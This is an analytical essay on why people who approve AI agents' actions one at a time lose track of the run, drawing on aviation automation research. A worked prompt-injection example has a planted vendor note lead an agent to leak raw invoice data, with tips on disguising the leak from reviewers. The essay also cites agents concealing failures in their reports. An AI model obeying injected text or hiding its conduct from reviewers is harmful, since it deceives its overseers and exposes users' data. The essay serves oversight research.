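# Loss of situation awareness in people who approve AI agents' actions one at a time

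## What an approval prompt shows, and what it means to be out of the loop

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act as well as write. Given a task, it can search a mailbox, run commands, edit files or send messages, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Some steps can do irreversible damage, so many agents wait for a person to allow or refuse them. The person sees the proposed step but may not have followed the work that led to it. Decades of research on pilots and other operators of automated machines give some reason to worry about this, because people who leave work to a machine tend to lose track of what it is doing and are slow to fix problems when it fails.

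A tool call is one action that an agent requests through software, such as a file edit, an email or a shell command (a line of text that the computer executes). It includes the action's arguments, which are details like the file name or the recipient. A run is everything the agent does on one task, in order. The task state is what the user has allowed, what the agent has already done, and what the files, accounts and data contain at a given moment of the run. A trace is whatever record of the run a person gets to see, such as a list of steps, the agent's stated reasons, screenshots or a summary. The approval prompt is the message that halts the agent until someone allows or refuses its next tool call.

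### From the agent's request to the click

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such prompt in an invented office task. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. The agent reads a note from a vendor. Someone has planted instructions in the note, a trick known as prompt injection, and they lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then requests a tool call to email the auditor with report.csv attached.

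The email has not been sent yet. A language model cannot send mail; it can only produce a request, which the surrounding program either executes or holds. Here the program holds the request and shows an approval prompt. The reviewer checks that the user permits the tool and named the recipient, and sees nothing unusual in the attachment's file name. The reviewer clicks "allow", the program sends the email, and the auditor receives the data that the user said to withhold.

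Hossain and colleagues describe a violation as cumulative when a tool call looks permitted on its own but earlier steps make it forbidden. A transfer to a recipient the user had ruled out would be a local violation, because the call and its arguments are enough to identify it.

Each approval covers one tool call. *Guarded Commits* (2026) lists Claude Code, Cursor and ChatGPT Workspace among the products that require approval of tool calls before they run, and objects that such gates leave no record of the approval in the workflow's own state. When the agent requests its next call, the reviewer sees a new prompt, again limited to one call.

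### What the prompt leaves out

Most people encounter these prompts in coding agents. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or modifies a file, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A typical prompt shows the command or proposed edit, perhaps a line of description, and a way to say yes or no. In their study, Hossain and colleagues distinguish the conventional prompt, which gives a short description of the action, from a fuller one that adds the exact arguments. Neither includes the restriction the user stated at the start or any of the run's history.

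Two cases from Anthropic's internal incident log illustrate how much the information missing from an approval prompt can matter. In one, a user told the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a body of code, and a developer usually keeps some on their own machine and shares others with colleagues through a server. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match names, and issued a delete command. In the other case, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a computation on a shared cluster. The agent looked through the running jobs, picked the one with the closest name, and tried to cancel it. In an approval prompt, the reviewer would see either call as a well-formed command with a definite target, but would not see that the agent had guessed the target.

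Many steps also never raise a prompt. Claude Code allows file reads and text searches on a fixed list without approval, since they cannot change anything. Users can also add rules that always allow certain commands. This is sensible, because a prompt for every file read would be impractical, but reading is also how hostile or misleading text gets into a run. Under rules like these, the agent in the invoice case would have opened the vendor's note without a prompt, so a reviewer who conscientiously answered every prompt would still have missed the step where the run went wrong.

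### Situation awareness, level by level

This reviewer lacks what is usually called situation awareness. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how people work with complex machines, defined the term in 1988 and published a full theory of it in 1995. Her definition has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen to them in the near future. The idea developed in aviation. *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a talk Endsley gave to the Royal Aeronautical Society in London, cites a review of 175 military mishaps that ranked poor situation awareness first among the causes, and her own review, which found it a major cause in 88% of the airline accidents that involved human error between 1989 and 1992. Reviewers assigned those causes knowing how each flight had ended, so the figures are better evidence of how well the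 label fits accidents than of how many accidents better awareness would have prevented.

For someone approving the branch deletion, perception means reading the command and noticing that it deletes every branch on the shared server whose name matches the pattern. This can fail if the reviewer sees only the agent's description of the command. It can also fail if the command runs a script that the agent wrote ten steps ago, because the reviewer then sees the whole command but learns almost nothing about what it will do. Anthropic had the same problem with its automatic checker, which it instructs to judge the contents of such a script and not the line that launches it.

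For comprehension, the reviewer also has to know which branches match the pattern, who works on them, whether their code exists anywhere else, and what the user allowed. "Clean up old branches" may have referred only to the copies on the user's own machine, which Anthropic gives as one reason for blocking the call. The prompt shows none of this task state.

Projection is foreseeing the result of an action. The same command to delete branches from a server could erase a week of a colleague's work, or go unnoticed because the branches were no longer in use. A reviewer can only predict which will happen through comprehension, so a gap in comprehension carries over into the prediction, however carefully they read the command.

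Endsley illustrates the difference between perceiving information and understanding it with the crash of a Boeing 757 on its approach to Cali, Colombia. The crew meant to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo, marked R on their chart, so they entered R into the flight computer. In the computer's database, R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft banked away from Cali. The crew took more than a minute to notice, then several minutes to work out what had happened. They turned back towards their course, but the aircraft was descending all the while. They knew their altitude, but there was no indication that they understood how close it put them to the terrain.

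Endsley partly blamed the display, which gave the crew good *local* awareness (a clear and accurate flight path) but poor *global* awareness (such as where the aircraft was in relation to landmarks). An approval prompt is much the same. If it includes the action's arguments, it shows the next step precisely, but the reviewer has to get the wider context from somewhere else.

### Being out of the loop

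The Cali crew's lost minutes are an example of the out-of-the-loop performance problem, in which people are worse at noticing a failure and taking over when automation has been doing the work. Endsley divides the problem into two parts, detecting that something has failed and then understanding the state of the system. She describes pilots in glass cockpits asking "What is it doing now?" and "Why is it doing that?", questions that will be familiar to anyone who has come back to a coding agent after a break.

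The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised this worry in "Ironies of Automation" in 1983, before the term existed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) restates her central irony for agents: the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness decay, and the less prepared the operator is when the system needs a human.

Endsley and Esin Kiris, who tested the out-of-the-loop problem on a navigation task with an expert system, attribute it to loss of skill and loss of situation awareness. They trace the loss of awareness to three causes. The first is reduced vigilance and complacency, as people watch a reliable system less closely than they should. The second is the shift from active to passive processing. A developer who lists the branches by hand has to read the list to write the next command, and so learns roughly what is on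 the server, while one who leaves this to an agent has at best seen the list scroll by. The third is a change in feedback. A developer working by hand sees error messages, warnings and suspiciously short output directly. When an agent runs the commands, the output goes to the model first, and the developer sees whatever part of it the interface shows.

Loss of skill is slower than loss of situation awareness. Mitchell and colleagues emphasize it, arguing that long use of AI systems wears down the abilities that oversight requires, and it may turn out to be the larger problem over a career. But theirs is a position paper, and much of its support comes from studies of essay writing, medicine and chat assistants, with only a few on people supervising agents. Loss of situation awareness matters more for a single approval, because even an expert whose skills are intact can lose track of a run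 in ten minutes.

The comparison with pilots does not fully hold, because an agent waits at an approval prompt, while an aircraft keeps descending as its crew thinks. The prompt also guarantees an interruption, whereas a pilot has to notice unaided that something is wrong. It is less clear how much the interruption helps, since prompts appear before harmless calls as well as harmful ones and the reviewer cannot tell from the interruption alone which kind this is. The pause does give the reviewer time to rebuild an understanding of the run, if the necessary information is within reach. Mitchell and colleagues think that it mostly is not. They list what an approver would have to keep in mind (the agent's goals, plan, prior actions and current progress) and conclude that present interfaces are not designed to support that load.

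### An alert reviewer at nine in the morning

Discussions of approval prompts tend to treat three different failures as one. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from answering many prompts. Anthropic's users accept 93% of prompts, and the company describes people who over time stop paying close attention to what they approve. Automation complacency is checking a system too little because it usually works. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021), MITRE's review of the aviation research, defines it, following the ASRS, the American reporting system for aviation incidents, as an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state" that leads to a lack of vigilance. Loss of situation awareness is a lack of knowledge, and it can occur without fatigue or misplaced trust.

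A reviewer can lack situation awareness without being fatigued or complacent. For example, a rested reviewer opens the first prompt of her day, a request to email report.csv to the auditor. She distrusts agents and reads the tool, the address and the file name twice. But she did not follow the run, and the prompt does not show that the file holds raw invoice rows, so she cannot find this out by reading the prompt more carefully.

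She can approve because the call looks fine, which lets the violation through, or refuse because she does not know, which on most mornings would block a legitimate email. This is why Hossain and colleagues test prompts by measuring both the unsafe approval rate, which is the share of harmful or forbidden requests that reviewers approve, and the legitimate approval rate, which is the share of harmless requests that they approve. A reviewer who refuses everything has a perfect unsafe approval rate but also blocks every harmless request. The reviewer in this case needs information about the run, or a way to get it. Fewer prompts and longer breaks would not help her, and a reminder to be careful would probably just push her towards refusing.

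In practice, fatigue, complacency and loss of situation awareness reinforce each other. A tired reviewer stops opening the agent's trace and so loses track of what the agent is doing, and Endsley counts complacency among the causes of lost awareness. Distinguishing them matters mostly for choosing remedies and interpreting experiments. A study of rested volunteers answering a dozen prompts can provide some evidence about missing knowledge, but very little about how a reviewer handles the two-hundredth prompt of a long week.

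### Who is at the prompt

How much a reviewer misses also depends on their position in the loop. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents that act in digital and physical settings, makes the general point that "human in the loop" covers many positions, including approving a plan, confirming a transaction and monitoring a stream, and that each gives the person different information. In its example, someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level argument.

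It helps to distinguish three kinds of reviewer who approve actions one at a time. The first has watched the run from the start. This person usually wrote the request, knows what it was meant to cover, and saw the raw rows go into the file, or at least could have. But watching is passive, and agents produce steps faster than most people can read them.

Another reviewer sets the task, leaves to do other work, and comes back to answer a prompt. Unlike a stranger, they know what they asked for, but everything else they know about the task dates from when they left. They remember a folder of invoices and an empty outbox, and unless the screen shows what has changed, they may judge the new request by that memory without noticing that it is out of date.

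The third kind of reviewer never saw the run. This could be a manager who signs off payments or an on-call engineer who approves changes to a live system for a whole team. They do not even have the user's original words unless somebody supplies them, though they are perhaps less likely than the returning user to think they are up to date. Volunteers in experiments are often in this position. The 80 people in Hossain and colleagues' study judged requests from agents whose tasks they had not set, and for half of them the interface did not show what the user had forbidden.

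## What can be judged from one action, and what depends on the steps before it

In the invoice task of Hossain and colleagues, the email to the auditor is forbidden because the user allowed "summary totals only", an earlier step copied raw rows into report.csv, and the email attaches that file. Of these three facts, the approval prompt shows only the attachment, by file name.

### Where the evidence sits

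Hossain and colleagues classify violations as local or cumulative by where the evidence is, which has little to do with how much damage the action does. The same leak can be either, depending on how the agent sends the data. If the agent had pasted the raw rows into the body of the email, a prompt with the full arguments would have shown them, and a reviewer who knew the rule could have refused immediately. Because the agent attached a file instead, the reviewer would have to look one step beyond the call to see the rows, so the violation is cumulative.

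Even when a single action breaks a rule on its own, the reviewer has to know the rule to notice. A manager who has never seen the user's blacklist can't tell a payment to a blacklisted supplier from any other payment. A reviewer can recognize a few harmful actions without such knowledge, such as a command that erases a disk, but many of the actions people delegate to agents are harmful only if they go against someone's wishes.

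Steps can also have a combined effect when no file passes between them. Suppose a user lets an agent spend up to €500 on office supplies, and it places three orders of €200. Each order is under the limit, but the third brings the total to €600, so whoever reviews it needs a running total. Or suppose an agent moves a salary sheet into a project folder and later asks to share the folder with a contractor. The reviewer needs to know what the folder contains now, which may have changed since the user last looked.

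### Events, lineage and three verdicts

Hossain and colleagues specify what a trusted program would have to record to judge the last call correctly. They represent the run so far as a sequence of events, e₁ to eₜ. Each event consists of the operation, the arguments the agent passed, the resources involved, the effects the program observed, and references to where the inputs came from. After every event the program updates the task state, Sₜ = F(Sₜ₋₁, eₜ), which covers resources, recipients, permissions and a lineage graph.

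Lineage is the descent of one file or document (an artifact, in their terms) from others. The links in the graph show that one artifact derives from another, that the agent copied it somewhere, or that someone gained access to it. When the agent writes a new artifact z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, the new one keeps the ancestry of them all:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

If the agent read the invoices and the vendor's note before writing report.csv, the file inherits the origins of both, even if it contains no text from the note. Hossain and colleagues chose this cautious rule so that the record never silently loses a sensitive origin.

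The caution has a consequence for the invoice task that they don't state. An honest file of totals also comes from the raw rows, since the agent has to add them up, so tracing a file back to those rows cannot by itself distinguish the report the user wanted from the leak. The agent produces the report by summing the rows and the leak by copying them, which is why they test a clause like "summary totals only" against how the outgoing file was derived as well as against the list of recipients.

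Before a consequential call *a*, the program projects its effect, Φ(Sₜ, *a*), which here is sending the auditor a file built from raw invoice rows. It compares that effect with the user's policy P and returns one of three verdicts: violation, allowed or unknown. It returns "unknown" when the lineage graph is too incomplete to decide, for example because a script wrote report.csv and the recorder did not capture what the script read. Hossain and colleagues keep this verdict separate so that missing evidence counts neither as safety nor as a detected violation. Similarly, a person who has no idea what is in report.csv would most accurately answer "I don't know", but a prompt with two buttons doesn't offer that answer.

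The definitions assume that the attacker controls content the agent meets, such as a document or an email, but cannot alter the policy, the event recorder or the gate that executes calls. Hossain and colleagues also claim no guarantee for unfamiliar tools, unobserved side effects or ambiguous policies. Much ordinary work involves ambiguous policies. "Summary totals only" is a clear rule, but with an instruction like "clean up old branches", a reviewer could know every step of the run and still be unsure whether the user had allowed the deletion.

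### Two runs, one prompt

Two runs of the invoice task can end in the same request, to email report.csv to the auditor. In one, the agent has added up the rows and written the totals to the file, and in the other it has copied the rows themselves. A person who takes the program's place and sees only the prompt can't tell which run it came from.

Let q be the probability that the reviewer approves this prompt. It can depend on anything about the reviewer, such as skill, caution or the time of day. It cannot depend on which run came before, because nothing in front of the reviewer differs between the two. The reviewer therefore approves the harmful email with probability q and refuses the legitimate one with probability 1 − q, and

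unsafe approval rate + wrongful refusal rate = q + (1 − q) = 1.

Suppose 100 such prompts arrive, 50 from each kind of run. On average, reviewers with different habits would do as follows.

| Share of prompts approved | Harmful emails sent (of 50) | Legitimate emails refused (of 50) | Errors in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 10% | 5 | 45 | 50 |

As a reviewer becomes more suspicious, the share of harmful mail let through falls by as much as the share of legitimate mail blocked rises. Reading the prompt twice can change q, but the two shares still add up to the same total.

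Harmful requests are probably much rarer than one in two, which gives the reviewer more reason to approve everything. Out of 1,000 identical prompts, 10 of them harmful, a reviewer who approves 90% will on average let through 9 harmful emails and block 99 legitimate ones. A reviewer who approves everything lets through one more harmful email and blocks no legitimate ones. If a harmful email does 100 times the damage of a wrongful refusal, approving every such prompt is the better policy when fewer than about 1 in 100 are harmful, and refusing every one is better above that. Either way, the reviewer can do no better than a blanket rule, which software could apply just as well.

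Harmful and harmless runs rarely produce identical prompts, but their prompts can overlap. The share of harmful requests approved plus the share of harmless requests refused cannot fall below 1 − D, where D is the total variation distance between the distributions of prompts from harmful and harmless runs. D is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. In Hossain and colleagues' user study, participants with the shortest prompt approved 55.0% of unsafe requests and refused 8.3% of legitimate ones. These rates add up to 63.3%, which is below 100%, so even that prompt must have contained some information about which requests were harmful.

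Two runs can reach the same approval prompt through different steps. A reviewer who remembers watching the agent copy the rows has information that the prompt lacks, and so can judge the two runs differently. A display of the run's history can also help, but only if it shows how the runs differ. The summary "prepared the report for the auditor" would fit both runs, so it wouldn't help the reviewer tell them apart.

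The reviewer's remaining option is to look for a cue in the arguments. A file of raw rows is usually much larger than a file of totals, so a prompt that lists the attachment's size would give an observant reviewer a hint. Opening the attachment would settle this case, but not one where the text is innocuous and only its source is confidential. An attacker also wants the prompt to look legitimate and can easily remove such cues. Whoever wrote the vendor's note could have told the agent to name the file summary_totals.csv and include only a few dozen of the most sensitive rows.

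### Why a reviewer misses the harmful step

Suppose the raw rows reach the auditor, and the user's company wants to know why the reviewer clicked "allow". There are three likely explanations, and what would probably have helped depends on which one is correct.

Reviewers may approve unsafe actions because the screen doesn't show the facts they need, a problem that would affect even an alert reviewer at her first prompt of the day. If so, errors should be as common early in a session as late. Reviewers who know the user's rule should still catch most violations visible in a single action, because the evidence is in the call itself. Showing the missing history should reduce unsafe approvals while leaving the number of legitimate approvals roughly unchanged.

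The reviewer may instead have seen the relevant facts without connecting them. A log might show the agent selecting raw rows, writing them to report.csv, taking twenty harmless steps, and then asking to send the file. A reviewer could remember all of these steps and still not realise what the auditor was about to receive. If this is the usual problem, reviewers should still approve unsafe actions when the history is displayed, and should do so more often as more steps separate the cause from the request. Longer logs would help little and might hurt, but rearranging the same facts to put the copying step next to the request to send should help. To make this comparison, Hossain and colleagues built two of their four interfaces with identical facts in different arrangements.

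If reviewers' attention wears down, they should approve more of both kinds of request as a session goes on and spend less time on each, and a break should partly reverse these changes. They should also approve local violations that are visible on the screen, such as a payment to a recipient listed there as banned. Missing facts cannot explain those mistakes, and better displays would do little to help reviewers who have stopped reading them.

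A simple model helps separate these effects in data. In it, a reviewer works out the relevant history on a share r of prompts, judges those correctly, and approves the rest with probability q. The unsafe approval rate is (1 − r)q and the wrongful refusal rate is (1 − r)(1 − q), so they sum to 1 − r. With r = 0.4 and q = 0.95, the reviewer approves 57% of harmful requests and refuses 3% of legitimate ones. If the facts are missing, r stays at zero. If they are present but hard to connect, r is low and depends on the layout. Fatigue lowers r over the day and probably pushes q towards 1.

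The sum of the two error rates therefore measures how much the reviewer knows, and the split between them measures how readily the reviewer approves. A study that reports only unsafe approvals cannot separate the two, and neither can one that reports only an acceptance rate. The 93% acceptance rate that Anthropic reports is consistent with any of the three explanations, and also with careful reviewers whose agents rarely ask for anything harmful.

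### From the cockpit to the approval prompt

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the out-of-the-loop problem carries over to AI agents. They reason that because developers build agents to choose their own steps, nobody can list and check every possible sequence in advance, so someone has to judge the steps as they happen. That person is usually the user, who is also trying to get something done. They describe the role as combining three older ones. The user prevents harm, as pilots do when they supervise automation; authorises consequential acts, as in the control of autonomous weapons; and supplies feedback for training, as people do in machine learning.

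Reviewing an agent's actions takes slow, deliberate thought. But a stream of routine decisions encourages quick, habitual answers, and people do not easily switch between the two in the middle of a task, so they fall back on shortcuts. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

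Mitchell and colleagues add a step that has no close counterpart in the cockpit. Developers may use approvals as a sign that an agent is doing well, and train it accordingly. A tired reviewer approves fluent, confident summaries without much scrutiny, so training on those approvals would favour such summaries, which make scrutiny even less likely. This mechanism is plausible but depends on how developers use approval data, and Mitchell and colleagues do not present a case in which the whole loop was measured.

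Mitchell and colleagues consider three objections. The first is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to assess, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. That is a real difference, but their other evidence is weaker. It consists of self-reports of flagging attention and brain recordings of people writing essays with a language model. They also point out that agents are improving faster than cognitive science can follow, but this is a point about the pace of research, and users might adapt before researchers have measured it.

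Other critics blame poor tooling and say that better explanations and fuller logs will fix the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but reply that explanations can be wrong, that people seldom study them in detail, and that no interface cures fatigue or makes up for a user who does not understand the work. The identical-prompt argument is a reason to separate two cases. When the facts are missing, the user needs better tooling or a reviewer who was watching, because skill and rest can't supply them. Mitchell and colleagues' reply is strongest for users who have the facts but lack the energy or expertise to use them.

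The last objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. The reply is that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that flexible systems will always fail at times because users want conflicting things. On this view, training on human preferences does not solve the problem, because people tend to prefer agreeable and confident output even when it makes them less vigilant.

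None of these objections concerns the approval prompt itself, which differs from a cockpit in ways that matter for the theory. The most obvious difference is that the agent's run pauses for approval, so catching up only takes the reviewer time. Experiments that measure how fast operators recover from a failure are therefore of little use for understanding approvals, where the important question is whether the reviewer makes the effort to catch up at all. Colleagues may keep editing the same files during the pause, and other agents may be working, but the pending call does not change.

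A coding agent's steps are also normally on file, so the reviewer can reread them as often as necessary, whereas an operator who missed a reading on a dial often could not get it back. But Mitchell and colleagues describe that record as dense, lengthy and spread across components that can change or disappear. They also cite work in which agents gave misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that concealed failures. Rereading helps much more when the reviewer has a log of what happened than when they have only the agent's own account.

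The approver often wrote the task, and so knows even the parts of the policy that they never typed. This helps a lot with local violations. With cumulative violations, it gives them one of the three pieces, the restriction, but doesn't make the copying step any easier to notice. Writing the task also gives the approver a reason to want the agent to finish, and refusing an action returns the work to them.

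Judging an approval prompt is harder than monitoring a cockpit in one respect. An operator watching for a malfunction is usually looking for something abnormal, such as a drifting reading or an aircraft banking the wrong way, but in the invoice task an attacker has made the harmful step look normal. Vigilance, which most of the automation literature is about preserving, does little against such an attack.

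So the theory partly applies. It gives good reason to expect that a reviewer who has not followed a run will know little about it when the prompt appears, but much less reason to expect that the reviewer will be unable to catch up.

### A disputed concept

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and technical systems work together, disagree about whether "situation awareness" explains anything. The doubts go back to the year Endsley published her full theory, when Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, accepted the term as a description of a phenomenon but warned against treating it as a cause. If the only sign that someone lost awareness is their mistake, lost awareness cannot also explain the mistake.

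Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, extended this into a criticism of a family of concepts, with automation complacency as their main example. A folk model, as they use the term, replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into things that researchers can measure. No evidence could refute it, and people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover. They wanted researchers to put less weight on inferred states of mind and to study the characteristics of performance.

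The charge of circular reasoning is a serious one for approvals. An inquiry explains nothing if it concludes that a reviewer approved the invoice email because she had lost situation awareness, and its only evidence for that loss is that she approved the email. "The prompt did not say that report.csv held raw rows" is a better finding, because someone can check it and then change the prompt.

In a 2008 reply, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. Citing a large body of experiments, they argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings, with computational models as a supplement. They also held that the concepts are distinct from performance and can be refuted. This answers the charge of circularity when researchers have measured awareness separately, for example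 by stopping a simulation and asking the pilot for the altitude, but not when an accident report infers lost awareness from the crash.

In *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015), Sidney Dekker worried about the use of the phrase "loss of situation awareness" in accident reports. He noted that 85% of the reports that Australia's transport safety investigators produced in 1996 referred to it, and described a prosecutor who cited it as proof of criminal negligence after an accident killed two people. He argued that the phrase only marks the gap between what an operator knew at the time and what an investigator knows afterwards. That gap is especially easy to find with AI agents, because after an incident the investigator can read the log of the entire run, while the reviewer may have had only one line of text and a file name.

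According to *Situation awareness*, Carsten and Vanderhaegen's 2015 editorial introducing the exchange, Endsley rejected the idea that her concept blames operators and saw it as a guide to better system design. In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, published the same year, she attributed the criticisms of her model to misreadings of it. Paul Salmon, Guy Walker and Neville Stanton took a different view in *Broken components versus broken systems*, whose subtitle states that systems, not people, lose situation awareness. That view fits the invoice case fairly well. The run's log showed all along that report.csv held raw rows, so the system of agent, software and reviewer had the information, but it didn't reach the reviewer, who had to decide.

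Bakdash (2021) and five co-authors pooled 678 associations between measured situation awareness and performance from 77 papers. The average correlation was 0.26, so differences in measured awareness account for about 7% of the variation in performance. Individual effects could plausibly lie between −0.15 and 0.60. They concluded that raising awareness may not meaningfully improve performance. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (2020), by some of the same researchers, criticises a synthesis by Endsley for selecting results by statistical significance, which inflates the average. A newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), reports a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. Of the seven influences on awareness it examined, the type of task had the strongest association,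 which fits poorly with blaming lapses on careless individuals.

The correlation of 0.26 between situation awareness and performance counts against the claim that awareness is just another name for doing well, because the two would then correlate far more strongly. But a link this weak and variable is also evidence against treating awareness as the main difference between good and bad decisions, although crude measures may hide part of the link.

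As far as these abstracts show, none of the studies involved someone approving an agent's tool call. The link between understanding and the decision could be stronger there, because the decision may depend on a single fact. Researchers can test this by asking reviewers what report.csv contains and recording whether they approve sending it. Hossain and colleagues did score comprehension separately from approval, so their study could record a reviewer who understood the run but still approved the email, or one who refused it without understanding why it was wrong.

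## Laboratory experiments on operators of automated systems

Experimenters who study automation try to measure what people know separately from how well they perform, to avoid circular reasoning about situation awareness. They usually stop the task and ask people what they know.

### Freezing the simulation

Endsley developed the best-known version, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in the late 1980s. Participants work in a simulator until the experimenter freezes it at a moment they cannot predict and blanks the displays. They then answer questions about the situation at that moment. An air traffic controller might have to say how high an aircraft was, whether it was following its instructions, and whether it was about to come too close to another. The experimenter marks the answers against the simulator's record. Because separate questions cover perception, comprehension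 and projection, researchers can detect a drop in one without a drop in the others.

The method does not require aircraft. An experimenter could pause an agent's run when the approval prompt appears, hide the screen, and ask which files the agent has written, whether any of them contains data the user restricted, and what the auditor will have after the email is sent.

Blanking the displays turns the test into one of memory. A controller who can't recall an aircraft's heading, but could read it off the radar in half a second, has lost little that matters. Frank Durso and colleagues therefore devised another technique, which leaves the displays on and times the answers, so that knowing where to look counts as a form of awareness. The timed version is probably the fairer test for a reviewer who can consult the run's log. A reviewer who needs five seconds to find out what report.csv contains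 is in a much better position than one who needs ten minutes, although both would fail the same memory question.

### When the expert system stops

Endsley and Kiris reported the classic experiment on the out-of-the-loop problem in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that recommends a choice by applying stored rules. The system's share of the decision varied across five settings. In the manual setting, participants decided alone. With decision support, the system recommended and the participant chose. In the consensual setting, the system chose but acted only if the participant agreed. In the monitored setting, it acted unless the participant vetoed its choice. Under full automation, the participant had no part in the decision.

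When the expert system failed, participants had to decide without it, and those with lower situation awareness took longer. Endsley and Kiris also found that how much awareness participants lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

People who had let the system decide could report the basic facts about as well as people who had worked by hand, but they had poorer comprehension of what those facts meant for their goals. Endsley and Kiris had proposed three causes of the loss, which were reduced vigilance, changed feedback and passive processing. If participants had stopped watching, or if the automated display had hidden information from them, they should have done badly on the basic facts too. Endsley and Kiris therefore concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause.

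This result suggests that showing approvers the facts is not enough. A developer who watches an agent's run may remember the steps without connecting them, because the agent chose them.

The consensual setting is the closest that older automation research comes to an approval prompt, but it differs considerably. A navigation decision is mostly self-contained, and the participant can see the relevant facts, whereas an agent's request may depend on a long chain of earlier steps. Endsley and Kiris also timed people who had to make a decision themselves after losing their aid, while an approver still has the aid and has to judge whether its proposal is a bad one.

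Operators seem to benefit somewhat from keeping the final decision. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), pilots who retained only the final decision to go ahead responded faster on a monitoring task than pilots working under full automation. This supports having an approval prompt rather than none, but it does not show that the person answering understands the request, since responding quickly to a signal requires only alertness.

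### Ten ways to divide the work

Endsley later ran a more ambitious experiment with David Kaber. They divided a task into four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. They assigned each function to the person, the computer or both, creating ten levels of automation, from manual control to a system that runs by itself.

*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) is an early account of the loss of situation awareness in operators of automated systems. Thirty university students watched boxes of various sizes and colours drift towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They earned points for eliminating a box, which took several seconds of processing, and lost points if it reached the centre first. They could not eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy.

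Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times at random intervals, and the student had to run the task by hand for a minute. In the other two, the simulation froze three times for SAGAT questions. The table below gives six of the ten levels and what distinguished each.

| Level | Who generates options | Who selects | Who implements | Notable result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
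| Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Most boxes missed |
| Action support | Person | Person | Both | Many more boxes processed than by hand |
| Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer | Many more boxes processed than by hand, but poor recovery from failure |
| Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer | Among the fewest boxes missed |
| Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer | Among the fewest boxes missed, better comprehension, but poor recovery |
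| Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer | Better comprehension |

Students recovered best from a failure if they had done part of the implementation themselves, for example by selecting boxes one at a time. They did worst after queuing boxes in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley think these students were concentrating on what to do next and so overlooked what was happening now. Similarly, a developer who gives an agent ten instructions, or approves a long plan, may start thinking about the next job and miss a step that is about to go wrong.

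The comprehension results were the opposite of those in the navigation study. Students understood the state of the task better when the computer helped select the strategy or selected it alone than when they selected it themselves, including when they did the whole job by hand. Workload probably explains the difference. The boxes kept coming, and Kaber and Endsley suggest that students who also had to choose a strategy had less time to look at the screen. Doing the work oneself helps comprehension only if it leaves some attention free, so it may help little when a developer is running five agents at once.

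An approval-gated agent is closest to the rigid system, in which the computer produces the options, the person picks one and the computer carries it out. A reviewer usually has less choice, since the prompt offers a single option to accept or refuse. Students using the rigid system missed few boxes but were not among those with better comprehension. So a person can make the choice without gaining much understanding from it.

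The results for automated decision making are the hardest to reconcile with the theory that people mainly need awareness in order to step in, because students at that level had better comprehension but some of the worst recoveries. One explanation is that the SAGAT questions covered which boxes mattered most and which the student had finished, and a student could know this without noticing that the computer had stopped. Kaber and Endsley also measured awareness and recovery in separate trials, so their data cannot link what a student knew at a given moment to how she handled a failure at that moment. Thirty students completed four trials each across ten levels, which seems to leave only about six failure trials and six awareness trials per level, so differences between neighbouring levels deserve little weight.

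*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports that students benefited most from automated implementation when the system worked normally, but recovered less well from failures if they had been removed from implementation. When the computer selected the option, they reported less workload and had higher situation awareness, but performed only slightly better. This fits the weak average correlation between awareness and performance that Bakdash and colleagues found across 77 papers.

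The 1999 paper also found that people and computers did worse when they generated options together than when either did it alone. In the boxes task, students processed fewer boxes at the shared levels. Reading and weighing someone else's suggestions takes time, and the task didn't pause while students did this. That time would matter less with an agent that waits for approval, though it may still matter to a reviewer with other work to do.

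If passive watching causes the loss of awareness, having people do part of the work by hand might help. Kaber's dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, tested something like this. Thirty people each did a control task at one of five levels of automation while also monitoring a gauge, and the automation was on for anywhere from none to all of the time. The proportion of time under automation had little effect on awareness or performance compared with the level of automation, although it did change how heavy the workload felt. This suggests that having a developer write every fifth command herself would probably improve her understanding less than changing which parts of the job the agent does.

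### Students and professionals

The students in these experiments had little practice at a task invented for the research. Trained operators know their systems far better and might maintain situation awareness when students lose it.

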